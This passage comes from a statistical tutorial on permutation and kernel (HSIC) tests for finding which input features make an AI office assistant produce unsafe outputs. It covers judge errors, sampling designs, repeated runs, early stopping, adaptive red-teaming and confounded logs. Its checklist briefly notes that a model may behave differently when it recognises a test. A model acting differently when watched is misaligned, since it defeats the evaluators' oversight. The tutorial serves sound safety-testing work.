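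The 28% loss understates the problem when unsafe outputs are rare, because the shrinkage factor leaves out the noise that false positives add. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, this judge labels about 5.9% as unsafe, and 85% of those labels are wrong. The table shows the approximate number of runs needed to detect a feature that triples the risk, again at a 5% significance level with 80% power.

| Judge | 5% against 15% | 0.5% against 1.5% |
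|---|---|---|
| No errors | 275 | 3,100 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.999 | 310 | 3,800 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 500 | 24,000 |

For rare events, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. The practical solution is to have people or a more careful judge check every output that the first judge labels unsafe. In 3,100 runs with a 1% unsafe rate, that means checking about 180 outputs to find the roughly 28 that are really unsafe. The people who check should not know which feature is under test.

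Errors affect graded scores differently. Sajadi shows that adding independent Gaussian noise to a variable has the same effect on HSIC as widening the variable's Gaussian kernel and multiplying the result by a number below 1. If the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the effect is like widening the kernel bandwidth from 1.5 to 2.1 and multiplying HSIC by 0.73. This is an approximation, because real judges give whole-number scores on a limited scale.

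### When the mistakes depend on the feature

When the judge's errors vary with the feature, even a small difference can cause a false finding. Suppose half of the emails are in English and half in Finnish, and the agent is unsafe in 1% of runs in both languages. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 in both, but its specificity is 0.95 in English and 0.90 in Finnish. It will label 5.9% of the English runs and 10.8% of the Finnish runs as unsafe. With 1,000 runs, a test at the 5% level would flag language about 80% of the time.

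Such errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose the judge never mislabels a safe output, but detects 90% of unsafe outputs in English and only 60% in Finnish. If the agent is unsafe in 10% of English runs and 15% of Finnish runs, the judge labels 9% of runs unsafe in each language. Target HSIC is then zero, although the agent is unsafe 50% more often in Finnish.

The most reliable check is the comparison with human labels in each language. It should use a random sample of outputs, including ones that the judge called safe. The tester can then check whether the judge's errors depend on the feature, using HSIC if the feature is a number or text. The tester should do this separately for outputs that people labeled safe and those they labeled unsafe. Otherwise, a real difference in the unsafe rate could look like a difference in the judge's accuracy. Detecting a difference between a specificity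 of 0.95 in one language and 0.90 in another with 80% power takes about 430 safe outputs in each language.

It takes less work to keep the agent's behaviour fixed and change only the feature. The tester translates the same transcripts from English to Finnish and has the judge score both versions. Any systematic difference must come from the judge or the translation. For other features, the tester may be able to hide the feature from the judge, for example by removing the persona text from the transcript. This stops the persona from directly affecting the judge's scores, but it can also remove context the judge needs to recognise harm. Repeating the screen with a different judge also helps, although two language models may share the same weakness in Finnish.

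If the judge's error rates differ between languages, the tester can solve the equation above for the true unsafe rate in each language. In the first example, this correctly gives 1% for both. But when unsafe outputs are rare, small errors in the judge's estimated error rates can distort the result. An error of one percentage point in the estimated specificity for English would change the estimated unsafe rate by 1.2 points, which is more than the rate itself. Having people check the outputs the judge labelled unsafe avoids this problem, but it can't find the unsafe outputs the judge missed.

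## How the runs must be sampled

The p-values described so far assume that the tester draws every run independently from the same distribution. Many tests of AI systems do not work this way. A tester may spread the inputs evenly, run every combination of a few features, repeat each scenario ten times, or keep changing a prompt until the agent misbehaves.

HSIC computed from such runs may still be a good estimate. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) proves that the estimate converges to the true HSIC even if each run depends on earlier ones, under mild conditions, mainly that the process behind the runs does not change over time. The p-value is easier to get wrong, because it compares the estimate with what chance would produce, and that depends on how the tester collected the runs. In every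 case below, the tester should shuffle the data only in ways that the sampling made equally likely.

### Why the rule works

I.i.d. runs meet the sampling requirement because, if a feature is irrelevant, every pairing of its values with the outputs is equally likely. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) defines this property, exchangeability, as having the same distribution after any reordering.

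Random assignment satisfies it too, even when the outputs depend on one another. Hemerik and Goeman (2019) explain why in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, using an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman tasted eight cups of tea and had to pick out the four into which the milk had been poured first. Fisher served the cups in one of 70 possible orders, chosen at random. If she could not taste the difference, her chance of picking all four correctly was 1 in 70 however she guessed, because the order was random. Likewise, a tester who assigns deadlines at random needs no assumption about how the agent's outputs relate to one another. If the deadline has no influence on any output, the outputs would have had the same distribution with the deadlines in any other order.

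In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) show that shuffling something nobody randomised can give a much smaller p-value than shuffling what was randomised. Six wards of an Australian hospital stopped providing weekend allied health services, one ward per month, and the researchers wanted to know whether patients then stayed longer. The trial randomised only the order of the wards, which has 720 possibilities. Comparing the real order with the other possible orders gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in log-transformed length of stay. Shuffling either the patients' months of admission or their wards gave a p-value that rounds to 0.0000. But nobody had assigned patients to months or wards at random, and the wards had different specialties.

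The valid test can be stronger with a different statistic. When Zhang and Zhao used one that adjusts for differences between wards, shuffling the ward order gave a p-value of 0.004. A tester can use any statistic as long as the shuffles match how the data were sampled.

According to *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026), a test whose shuffles are not equally likely loses its guarantee in finite samples, but some such tests, for example of a mean or a median, become accurate as the sample grows. This helps little when a tester has only 500 runs and a strict threshold for 20 features.

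Shuffling the feature is also safer than shuffling the outputs. The two are equivalent for ordinary HSIC, but Sarazin describes a related statistic that uses all the features at once. With that statistic, shuffling the outputs would break their link with every feature, and the result would be a test of whether all the features together are irrelevant. Shuffling one feature's column keeps the other features paired with their outputs.

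### Space-filling designs

Engineers often use the same runs to screen inputs and to build a surrogate, which needs runs that cover the input space evenly. The usual choice is a *Latin hypercube*. For $n$ runs, the tester divides each feature's range into $n$ equally likely intervals and uses every interval exactly once. This is a Latin hypercube with five runs and two features:

| Run | Deadline | Prompt length |
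|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–30 hours | 0–200 words |
| 2 | 0–10 hours | 600–800 words |
| 3 | 40–50 hours | 400–600 words |
| 4 | 10–20 hours | 800–1,000 words |
| 5 | 30–40 hours | 200–400 words |

Within each interval, the tester picks a value at random. For a yes-or-no feature, the lower half of the intervals can stand for "no" and the upper half for "yes", so exactly half of the runs get each value.

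Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2024), in *Quantization-based LHS for dependent inputs*, give the standard recipe. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value of feature $k$ in run $i$ is

$$V_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k(i) - 1 + U_{ik}}{n}$$

where $\pi_k$ is a random ordering of the numbers 1 to $n$, and $U_{ik}$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature has its own ordering, drawn independently of the others. When the tester estimates an average, the variance is at most $n/(n-1)$ times that of i.i.d. runs and often much lower. With 500 runs, the worst case is an increase of 0.2%.

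These runs are not independent, since a deadline of 25 hours in run 1 rules out deadlines of 20 to 30 hours in the other four. Shuffling one column is nevertheless valid for the no-influence null. Suppose the tester applies a fixed shuffle $\sigma$ to column $k$, so that run $i$ gets the value

$$V_{\sigma(i)k} = \frac{\pi_k(\sigma(i)) - 1 + U_{\sigma(i)k}}{n}$$

A random ordering followed by a fixed shuffle is still a random ordering, with all $n!$ possibilities equally likely. The numbers $U_{ik}$ are i.i.d., so shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution. The shuffled column therefore has the same distribution as the original and is still independent of the other columns. If feature $k$ has no influence, the outputs depend only on the other columns and the model's own randomness. Column $k$ is then independent of the outputs, and every shuffle of it was equally likely to be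 the real design.

The argument does not cover the marginal null. Suppose the agent is unsafe exactly when either the deadline or the prompt length is in the upper half of its range, but not both. In a Latin hypercube with 500 runs, the unsafe runs always split exactly evenly between short and long deadlines, but after a shuffle they split only roughly evenly, so a test that compares short with long deadlines would never flag the deadline. The difference is minor here, because with i.i.d. runs the test would flag the deadline only 5% of the time, but it shows that the false-alarm rate for the marginal null can differ from the chosen level.

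*Optimised* Latin hypercubes lose the guarantee for the no-influence null as well. Software can generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose points are furthest apart or whose columns are least correlated. This selection makes the orderings of the columns dependent on each other. Many shuffles of a column would give a design the software would have rejected, so the shuffles were not all equally likely.

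Suppose the harm score depends only on the deadline, and the software has made every other column nearly uncorrelated with the deadline. Prompt length is then less related to the score than it would be by chance, while the shuffled columns show the usual amount of chance association. As a result, the test flags prompt length less often than its nominal false-positive rate. It can also miss a weak real effect, because it compares that effect with too much noise. With other designs and models, the test could instead flag features too often.

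The simplest repair is to use a plain Latin hypercube. A tester who still wants low correlations can set an acceptance rule in advance. For example, the tester might generate plain Latin hypercubes until one has correlations between -0.1 and 0.1 for every pair of its 20 columns. With 500 runs, roughly one design in 135 passes. To test a feature, the tester shuffles its column and discards every shuffle that breaks the rule, which leaves about three in five. The remaining shuffles were all equally likely, so the p-value is exact again. For medical trials that redraw the assignment until the treatment groups are similar, Zhang and Zhao likewise recommend basing the test on the distribution of accepted assignments.

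The *conditional randomisation test* is more general. The tester keeps the outputs and the other 19 columns, redraws the feature's column from its known distribution given those columns, and computes HSIC again. The p-value formula is the same as for a permutation test, with redraws in place of shuffles. If the feature has no influence, the real column is one more draw from the same distribution, so the test is valid for any design whose distribution the tester can simulate. El Amri and Marrel used this test in 2024 to extend HSIC screening to space-filling designs.

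For features drawn independently, the redraw means drawing 500 new deadlines. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) describes a variant that reuses the observed values but makes some shuffles more likely than others to account for the other features. Both methods need the feature's distribution. A tester who generates scenarios with a program knows this distribution, but someone who analyses logs of real use has to estimate it.

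### Full grids of conditions

With only a few features, a tester can run every combination. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* to study how well language models find harmful sentences in long prompts. They combined four prompt lengths with four proportions, four placements and three types of harmful text, and ran each of the 192 combinations 128 times.

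In a grid, the tester chooses the feature values instead of drawing them at random, so random assignment can't justify shuffling the whole column. But if prompt length has no influence, all runs with the same proportion, position and type of harmful text have the same output distribution, whatever their length. The tester can therefore shuffle prompt length within each of the 48 combinations of the other three features. Each combination contains 512 runs, 128 of each length.

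When the runs form a balanced grid, shuffling a feature's whole column usually makes the permutation test too cautious. Suppose a grid has 100 runs for each combination of human review and stated goal. The agent is unsafe in 40% of runs without review and never with review, and the goal has no effect. Exactly half of the unreviewed runs have a goal, but shuffling the whole column can give a goal to more than half of them, an imbalance that cannot occur in the grid. The shuffled HSIC values are then too spread out, and a test at the 5% level flags the goal only about 2.4% of the time. Shuffling separately within the reviewed and unreviewed runs brings this rate back to 5% and makes real effects easier to detect.

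Grids are impractical for the office assistant's 20 features. If the tester runs only some of the combinations, most groups will contain a single run, which leaves nothing to shuffle. Random draws avoid this problem.

Shuffling within a group also assumes that the runs in the group are independent. Ghorbanpour and Fraser sampled new sentences for every run. If they had sent the same text 128 times, the runs would not have been independent, because they would all have shared that text's peculiarities.

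### Repeated runs of one scenario

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often run each scenario several times. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how the agent behaves in that scenario, but they provide little information about how scenarios with a stated goal differ from scenarios without one.

Suppose the tester writes 100 scenarios, half of them with a stated goal, and runs each one 10 times. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outputs of two runs of the same scenario. A value of 0.5 means that half of the variation in the outputs comes from differences between scenarios. If a single output has variance $s^2$, the average of $m$ runs of one scenario has variance

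$$s^2\,\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

For ten independent runs this would be $0.1s^2$. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is $0.55s^2$, so ten runs of one scenario carry about as much information about the goal as 1.8 independent runs. The effective sample size for $n$ runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{1{,}000}{5.5} \approx 182$$

More repeats barely help, because even unlimited runs of the same 100 scenarios would give an effective sample size of at most $100/0.5 = 200$. The table shows how this size changes when the tester divides 1,000 runs differently.

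| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective size, $\rho = 0.1$ | Effective size, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 909 | 667 |
| 200 | 5 | 714 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 | 182 |
| 20 | 50 | 169 | 39 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 20 |

An ordinary permutation test treats the 1,000 runs as independent. With 100 scenarios, 10 runs of each and $\rho = 0.5$, a test at the 5% level would flag an irrelevant goal about 40% of the time. A screen of 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features of this kind would produce about eight false alarms.

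The tester can fix this by shuffling at the level of the *randomisation unit*, the thing to which they assigned the feature value, which here is the scenario. They keep each scenario's ten outputs together and shuffle the goal among the 100 scenarios, so that all ten runs receive the same new value. HSIC can still use all 1,000 runs. If the output is the yes-or-no unsafe label, the tester can instead replace each scenario's runs with the share that were unsafe and use a linear kernel on that share. This gives the same p-value when every scenario has the same number of runs.

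The number of units also limits how small the p-value can be. There are only 252 ways to assign a goal to five of ten scenarios. Even if the output is always unsafe in the scenarios with a goal and never unsafe in the others, the p-value is $2/252$, or about 0.008. That is above the Bonferroni threshold for 20 features, no matter how many times the tester runs each scenario.

Repeats are much more useful for a feature that varies within a scenario. Suppose the tester switches human review on for five of the ten runs, chosen at random, in each of the same 100 scenarios. The run is now the unit of randomisation, so the tester shuffles the review labels within each scenario. Differences between scenarios cancel out because each scenario appears both with and without review. If review has a similar effect everywhere and $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as $1{,}000/(1-0.5)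 = 2{,}000$ independent ones. The same data set can therefore provide much stronger evidence about review than about the goal.

For features that belong to the scenario, new scenarios beat repeats unless they are expensive to make. If preparing a scenario costs $c$ times as much as a run, the best number of runs per scenario is about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and hand-written scenarios that each cost nine times as much as a run, three runs per scenario is best. When a program fills in the features and a language model writes the text, a new scenario costs little more than a repeat run, so one run per scenario is best. However, the new scenarios have to be really new. If a program makes 100 scenarios by changing the names in five templates, and each template has a fixed deadline, the sample has only five units for the deadline, one per template.

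### Conversations and agents with memory

Neighbouring turns in a conversation tend to be similar, and an agent with memory may carry a mistake from one task into the next. If the tester can start fresh conversations, the best solution is to treat each conversation as one sample. The tester clears the agent's memory before each one, assigns the features once per conversation, and records a single output, such as the worst harm score of any turn. The shuffle then moves feature values between whole conversations, so dependence between turns no longer matters.

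A log from a single agent that has worked for weeks with the same memory does not provide independent runs. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the agent's workload is related to harm. Both may rise and fall slowly, so 1,000 log entries might contain only a dozen busy periods and a dozen bad ones, and a few of these can easily coincide by chance. Shuffling individual entries would break up these periods and make the overlap seem much less likely to occur by chance than it is.

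Diz-Castro and colleagues test such data with a *wild bootstrap*, which leaves the data in order and reweights it. The tester draws a random multiplier $r_i$ with mean zero for each entry and computes

$$\mathrm{HSIC}^* = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(r_i - \bar r)(r_j - \bar r)\,\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}$$

where $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the centred similarity tables and $\bar r$ is the average multiplier. Repeating this many times gives a distribution to compare with the observed HSIC. Neighbouring entries get similar multipliers, so whole stretches of the log gain or lose weight together. This reproduces the extra chance variation that slow movements cause. A window length determines how far apart two entries can be and still have related multipliers.

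The table gives the false-alarm rates of HSIC with Gaussian kernels on simulated pairs of unrelated series, at a nominal level of 5% and with 1,000 points per series. Each point is a random curve that partly depends on the previous one. The strength of this dependence is on a scale where 1 would make the series unstable.

| Dependence on the previous value | Independent multipliers | Window of 8 | Window of 20 | Window of 40 |
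|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.30 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.61 | 16.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.91 | 91.9% | 24.4% | 10.2% | 5.8% |

Weak dependence within each series did no harm, but when the dependence was strong, a test that ignored it flagged unrelated series as related 92% of the time. A wide window nearly solved the problem for 1,000 points, but with 100 points even the widest window gave 9.6% false positives. Too wide a window makes the test overcautious, and no automatic way to choose the width yet comes with a guarantee. The test also assumes that the process does not change over time, which may be false for an agent that is still filling its memory.

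An older method, from 2014, shifts the whole series of outputs relative to the series of features, keeping each in its original order. Diz-Castro and colleagues point out that it needs a stronger assumption, that the two series are entirely independent, whereas the null hypothesis usually concerns only the feature and output at the same moment.

Memory can also delay an effect. In another of their simulations, each value depended on the one two steps earlier but was independent of the one immediately before it. With 1,000 points, the Gaussian-kernel test always detected the dependence at a gap of two steps. At a gap of one step, it flagged 7.5% of the samples, not far above the 5% expected by chance. A tester who compares each instruction only with the agent's next action would miss an influence that takes two steps to appear. Testing several gaps, with a correction for the extra tests, is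 therefore worthwhile.

### Adaptive red-teaming and early stopping

Red-teamers look for unsafe behaviour by adjusting prompts in response to the model's outputs. Suppose a red-teamer gets an unsafe output from a Finnish email with an unusual persona, then tries 50 small variations of it, most of which also produce unsafe outputs. Finnish is now strongly associated with harm in the log, although the persona may be entirely responsible. An ordinary permutation test treats the 50 variations as independent evidence about the language, even though they all derive from the same email.

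The red-teamer can still use the log to find features to test. To test them, the red-teamer can take the successful prompts and draw new runs in which the language, persona and other features vary at random. Each original prompt is then like a scenario with many runs, and the red-teamer shuffles the feature values among the runs of the same prompt.

Early stopping makes false flags more likely, even when every run is random. If the tester checks the p-value after every 100 runs and stops as soon as it is below 0.05, an irrelevant yes-or-no feature has about a 14% chance of being flagged within 500 runs. With no limit on the number of runs, it will almost certainly be flagged eventually. The "sequential" permutation test in the R Project's sensitivity package does not correct this, because it only decides when to stop shuffling a fixed data set.

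Some stopping rules keep the permutation test valid. For example, a tester can continue until there are 30 unsafe outputs. The decision to stop then depends only on the outputs, so if a feature is irrelevant, all pairings of its values with the outputs remain equally likely. This rule works well for rare events because the number of unsafe outputs largely determines the test's power.

A tester who wants to check the evidence as it accumulates needs a test designed for that. Suppose a fresh coin toss decides whether each run has a stated goal. If the goal has no influence, every unsafe output is equally likely to come with a goal or without one. The tester starts with a score of 1. An unsafe output with a goal multiplies the score by 1.5, an unsafe output without a goal multiplies it by 0.5, and a safe output leaves it unchanged. The two factors average 1, so the score has no tendency to grow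 if the goal has no influence. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the score after every run and stop whenever it reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

Eight unsafe outputs in a row from runs with a stated goal would raise the score above 20, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$. If the agent is unsafe in 15% of runs with a goal and 5% without, the score reaches 20 after about 25 unsafe outputs on average, or roughly 250 runs. A fixed-sample test needs about 275 runs for 80% power. This score detects only an increase in risk. A second score with the factors reversed detects a decrease, and the average of the two covers both. To screen 20 features with a Bonferroni correction, the tester would raise the threshold from 20 to 400.

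The same score works during adaptive red-teaming. The red-teamer can use earlier results to choose everything else in the prompt, as long as the coin toss comes after those choices and the red-teamer does not override it. Each toss is still fair, whatever happened before.

This simple version needs a yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no output. In 2023, Podkopaev and colleagues published a sequential test based on HSIC that extends the idea to other kinds of data, so it can be used with deadlines and persona texts. The test uses kernels to learn from earlier runs which pairings of feature and output to expect, then bets on those pairings in later runs. Such tests usually need more runs than a fixed-sample test to reach the same power.

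### Model updates during testing

Companies sometimes update a hosted model during a test. Suppose an update raises the office assistant's unsafe rate from 5% to 15%. If the tester ran 200 English scenarios before the update and 200 Finnish ones after it, a test at the 5% level would flag language 92% of the time, just as it would if Finnish had tripled the risk. No shuffle can fix this, because the new version was never run in English.

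Randomising the order of the runs protects against this, because each version then receives every language. With a fresh random draw for each run, the ordinary shuffle stays valid even if nobody notices the update, for the same reason that the tea taster's habits did not matter.

Shuffling only among runs from the same day or version is often better, because it removes the difference between versions from the comparison. This reduces the chance variation by only about 3% if an update raises the unsafe rate from 5% to 15%, but by 25% if it raises the rate from zero to 40%. Shuffling within these groups is necessary if the tester randomised the order only within each day, or changed the distribution of a feature partway through. For example, if the tester includes human review in half of the runs in the first week and a tenth of them in the second, some reorderings of the whole column are more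 likely than others. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) shows how to obtain valid p-values when shuffles are not equally likely, but shuffling within each week is simpler.

In the Australian hospital trial, stays grew longer over the seven months while more and more wards lost their weekend services, so the trend alone made removing the services look harmful. Of Zhang and Zhao's statistics, only the one that adjusted for both ward and month gave similar results whichever variables they shuffled.

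The tester should use one model version for all runs where the provider allows it, and otherwise record the version and date of every run, because a result averaged over two versions may describe neither. The judge is also a model and may be updated between runs. An easy way to avoid that problem is to store the transcripts and score them all at the end, in random order and with one version of the judge.

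### A checklist for the sampling plan

- Write down the distribution of every feature, and draw the values with a program that records them.
- Prefer i.i.d. draws or a plain Latin hypercube. If the design must satisfy a further condition, fix an acceptance rule and apply it to the shuffles too.
- Name the randomisation unit of each feature, such as the template, the scenario, the conversation or the run, and shuffle at that level.
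- Spend the budget on new scenarios before repeats, unless the feature varies within scenarios.
- Clear the agent's memory between units.
- Fix the number of runs or of unsafe outputs in advance, or use a sequential test.
- Run everything in random order, and record the date and the versions of the model and the judge.
- Report the input distribution with the results, because the findings hold only for that distribution.
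- Read a sample of the scenarios before starting. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and randomly combined features can make a scenario look artificial. Record whether the agent mentions a test, but keep those runs in the main analysis, because dropping them can create associations between features that the tester drew independently.

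## Input features that are correlated with one another

In the office-assistant example, the tester drew all 20 features independently, but the features of real conversations are rarely independent. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 conversations with a chat assistant, half of them with long prompts. Long prompts ask for role-play, in which the assistant speaks as a fictional character, more often than short ones do. Also suppose that only role-play raises the unsafe rate.

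| | Long prompts | Short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40 unsafe of 200 (20%) | 10 unsafe of 50 (20%) |
| No role-play | 6 unsafe of 300 (2%) | 9 unsafe of 450 (2%) |
| All conversations | 46 unsafe of 500 (9.2%) | 19 unsafe of 500 (3.8%) |

Prompt length makes no difference to the unsafe rate within either kind of conversation, with or without role-play. But long prompts have more than twice the unsafe rate of short ones overall, because 40% of long prompts ask for role-play, compared with only 10% of short ones. The HSIC between length and the unsafe event is 0.0007, with a permutation p-value below 0.001. A screen of 20 features would flag length even with a Bonferroni correction.

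The test correctly detected that prompt length and unsafe outputs are dependent in these logs, and the company could use length to help predict which conversations need checking. But the test does not show why they are dependent, and making prompts shorter would not make the assistant any safer.

Correlation can also hide a real effect. Suppose a long prompt doubles the risk of an unsafe output, from 4% to 8% without human review and from 1% to 2% with it. If 80% of long prompts and 20% of short ones get a review, the unsafe rates are 3.2% for long prompts and 3.4% for short ones, and length looks irrelevant.

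### Randomised and logged features

If the tester sets the prompt length at random, role-play will be about equally common among long and short prompts. The same is true of everything else settled before the assignment, including unrecorded factors such as what the user wants. A dependence between prompt length and unsafe outputs that is too strong to be chance must then come from the assignment, so it supports a causal reading.

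In logs, the same dependence could arise because something else affects both the feature and the output, as role-play does here. The output can also affect the feature. For example, users may keep talking to an assistant that has agreed to something harmful, which would make unsafe conversations longer.

The simplest remedy is to shuffle length separately within the role-play conversations and within the others, so that only conversations of the same kind are compared. In the table above, this completely removes the apparent effect of length. However, the remedy works only for features recorded in the logs. If users who want harmful material tend to write long prompts, and the logs do not record what users want, no reanalysis can rule out user intent as the explanation.

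Adjusting for every feature is also a mistake. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) gives the usual rules from causal inference. A tester should adjust for confounders, which influence both the feature and the output, but not for colliders, which the feature and the output both influence. Mediators, which lie on the path from the feature to the output, need adjustment only if the tester wants the direct effect. Role-play is a confounder when the tester studies length, but length may be a mediator when the tester studies role-play, because acting out a scene takes more words. If length did affect safety, adjusting for it would remove part of the effect of role-play.

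### Keeping only some of the conversations

Filtering logs can create dependence between otherwise independent features, as can keeping only the unsafe runs for conditional HSIC. Suppose that among 10,000 conversations, 20% involve role-play and 20% are about medicine, independently of one another. The unsafe rate is again 20% with role-play and 2% without, whatever the topic. The company keeps only the conversations that a filter flags for role-play, a medical topic, or both.

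| | Flagged conversations | With role-play | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical topic | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 112 (5.6%) |
| Other topic | 1,600 | 1,600 (100%) | 320 (20%) |

The filter kept conversations on non-medical topics only if they involved role-play, so medical topics seem to make the assistant much safer when we look only at the flagged conversations. Comparing only role-play conversations corrects this error, since 20% of them are unsafe in both rows.

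Adjusting for other features can't correct the estimate if the filter reacts to the output. For example, if the filter flags conversations that are medical or have unsafe outputs, every flagged conversation on another topic has an unsafe output. The company would need a random sample of all conversations, taken before the filter. Alternatively, it can reweight the logs if it knows the probability that the filter keeps each kind of conversation and none of these probabilities is zero.

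### Changing one feature of a text

The tester's program assigns the feature values at random, but the agent reads a text based on those values. Suppose a language model writes each office scenario from the 20 values drawn. Scenarios that state a goal need extra sentences, and the model may also make them sound more urgent. Any effect still comes from the assignment, but the agent may be responding to the urgency rather than the goal.

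Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the feature with the words that express it. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

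They also reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical decisions by language models, this time using a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text as the baseline. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, fewer than the six or so expected by chance at an uncorrected 5% level. The method can still find real effects, since it detected clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

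An HSIC screen accounts for new wording that changes the agent's behaviour in random directions. Such wording adds the same noise to scenarios with and without a goal, and shuffling the goal labels across scenarios reproduces that noise. But shuffling can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of changes that regularly come with it, such as 80 extra words.

The tester should therefore check the finished texts:

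- Measure each scenario's length, tone and reading level, and use HSIC to test whether any of them depends on the assigned goal.
- Ask a person or a model that hasn't seen the assigned values to read them back from the text. A scenario assigned "no goal" may imply one.
- Use several wordings for each value, and see whether the effect is similar for all of them.

If the goal affects length, the tester can give the writing model a target length and regenerate all the scenarios. Discarding only the scenarios that are too long would be another form of selection.

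Another approach is to give both versions of a text the same side effects. *RATE* (2024) does this for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. A language model rewrites a response to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change that attribute back. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, cancels the side effects they share, but not those that occur in only one direction.

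### Conditional independence tests

With logs, the tester wants to know whether a feature $X$ still carries information about the output $Y$ once the other recorded features, $C$, are known. If it does not, $X$ and $Y$ are *conditionally independent* given $C$. If $C$ only records whether a conversation uses role-play, the tester can check this by shuffling within the two groups. This doesn't work when $C$ includes the time of day, the user's past activity and an embedding of the prompt, because no two conversations share the same value of $C$ and so they can't be grouped.

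The *kernel-based conditional independence* (KCI) test uses regression instead. Ordinary HSIC centres its similarity tables by subtracting averages over all runs. KCI subtracts the averages that one would expect given $C$:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the kernel transformations of $X$ from $C$. The prediction is the *conditional mean embedding* of $X$, which represents the whole distribution of $X$ at a given value of $C$.
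2. Do the same for $Y$.
3. Subtract the predictions, and compute the similarity of every pair of runs from what is left. Call the resulting tables $K^c$ and $L^c$.
4. Average the products, giving more weight to pairs of runs with similar values of $C$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KCI}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k_C(c_i, c_j)\, K^c_{ij}\, L^c_{ij}$$

The kernel $k_C$ matters when the dependence between $X$ and $Y$ changes direction with $C$. If long prompts raise the risk for new users and lower it for experienced ones, the two effects could cancel in an average over all users. $k_C$ reduces this cancellation by weighting pairs of users by similarity, so that new users are compared mostly with other new users. With exact predictions and Gaussian kernels, the true KCI is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $C$.

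If you predict the average $X$ and $Y$ from $C$ and run an ordinary HSIC test on the residuals, the test can find dependence even when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $C$. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives a simple example. Suppose prompt length and harm score both vary more among heavy users but are otherwise unrelated. Large residuals in length, whether positive or negative, then tend to occur with large residuals in harm score. HSIC will detect this, although length carries no information about harm for users with the same level of activity.

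### Why no conditional test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters prove that testing whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $C$ has no general solution when $C$ is continuous. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent, then its power is also at most 5% against every continuous distribution in which they are not, however many runs the tester has. The permutation test for unconditional independence does not have this limit.

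*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains the result with an extreme example. $X$ and $Y$ are each the thirtieth decimal digit of $C$ plus separate random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is 0.89, while $C$ looks unrelated to both. Yet once the digit is known, $X$ gives no further information about $Y$. In practice, such data look just like data in which $X$ affects $Y$ directly, so a test that avoids flagging this example must also miss that direct effect.

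The tester can get around the theorem in two ways. If $C$ has only a few values, the tester can run the test separately for each value. If the tester knows the distribution of $X$ given $C$, the conditional randomisation test is valid, but this distribution is rarely known when the data come from logs.

### Why conditional tests fail in practice

These tests often raise false alarms on ordinary data, where hidden digits are not the cause. He et al. trace these false alarms to errors in the two regressions. For example, one regression might predict slightly too short a prompt for night-time users, and the other slightly too low a risk. Night-time conversations would then have both leftover length and leftover risk, which looks like a link between the two.

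If the tester adds runs to the test without improving the regressions, the test will eventually flag an irrelevant feature almost every time. The regression errors stay fixed, so the test statistic settles at a positive value, while the threshold for flagging falls in proportion to $1/n$.

In one simulation, He and colleagues used 200 points to fit the regressions and another 200 for the test, at a nominal level of 5%. The false-alarm rate was 21% when $X$ and $Y$ depended on the same one of $C$'s three dimensions, and 10% when they depended on different ones, which made the errors less likely to coincide. These rates come from 100 repetitions, so the 10% rate is uncertain by about three percentage points.

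A simpler simulation with a one-dimensional $C$ showed how the bandwidth of $k_C$ affects the test. When there was real dependence, its direction alternated along $C$ and averaged out to zero. A very wide bandwidth blurred the opposite directions together, and a very narrow one left too few similar pairs. Choosing the bandwidth to maximise power avoided both problems, but with only 200 points for the regressions, it tended to select bandwidths at which the false-alarm rate rose sharply. With 1,000 points, the false-alarm rate stayed under control at every bandwidth. A permutation test would prevent inflated false-alarm rates in an ordinary HSIC test, but no equivalent exists here.

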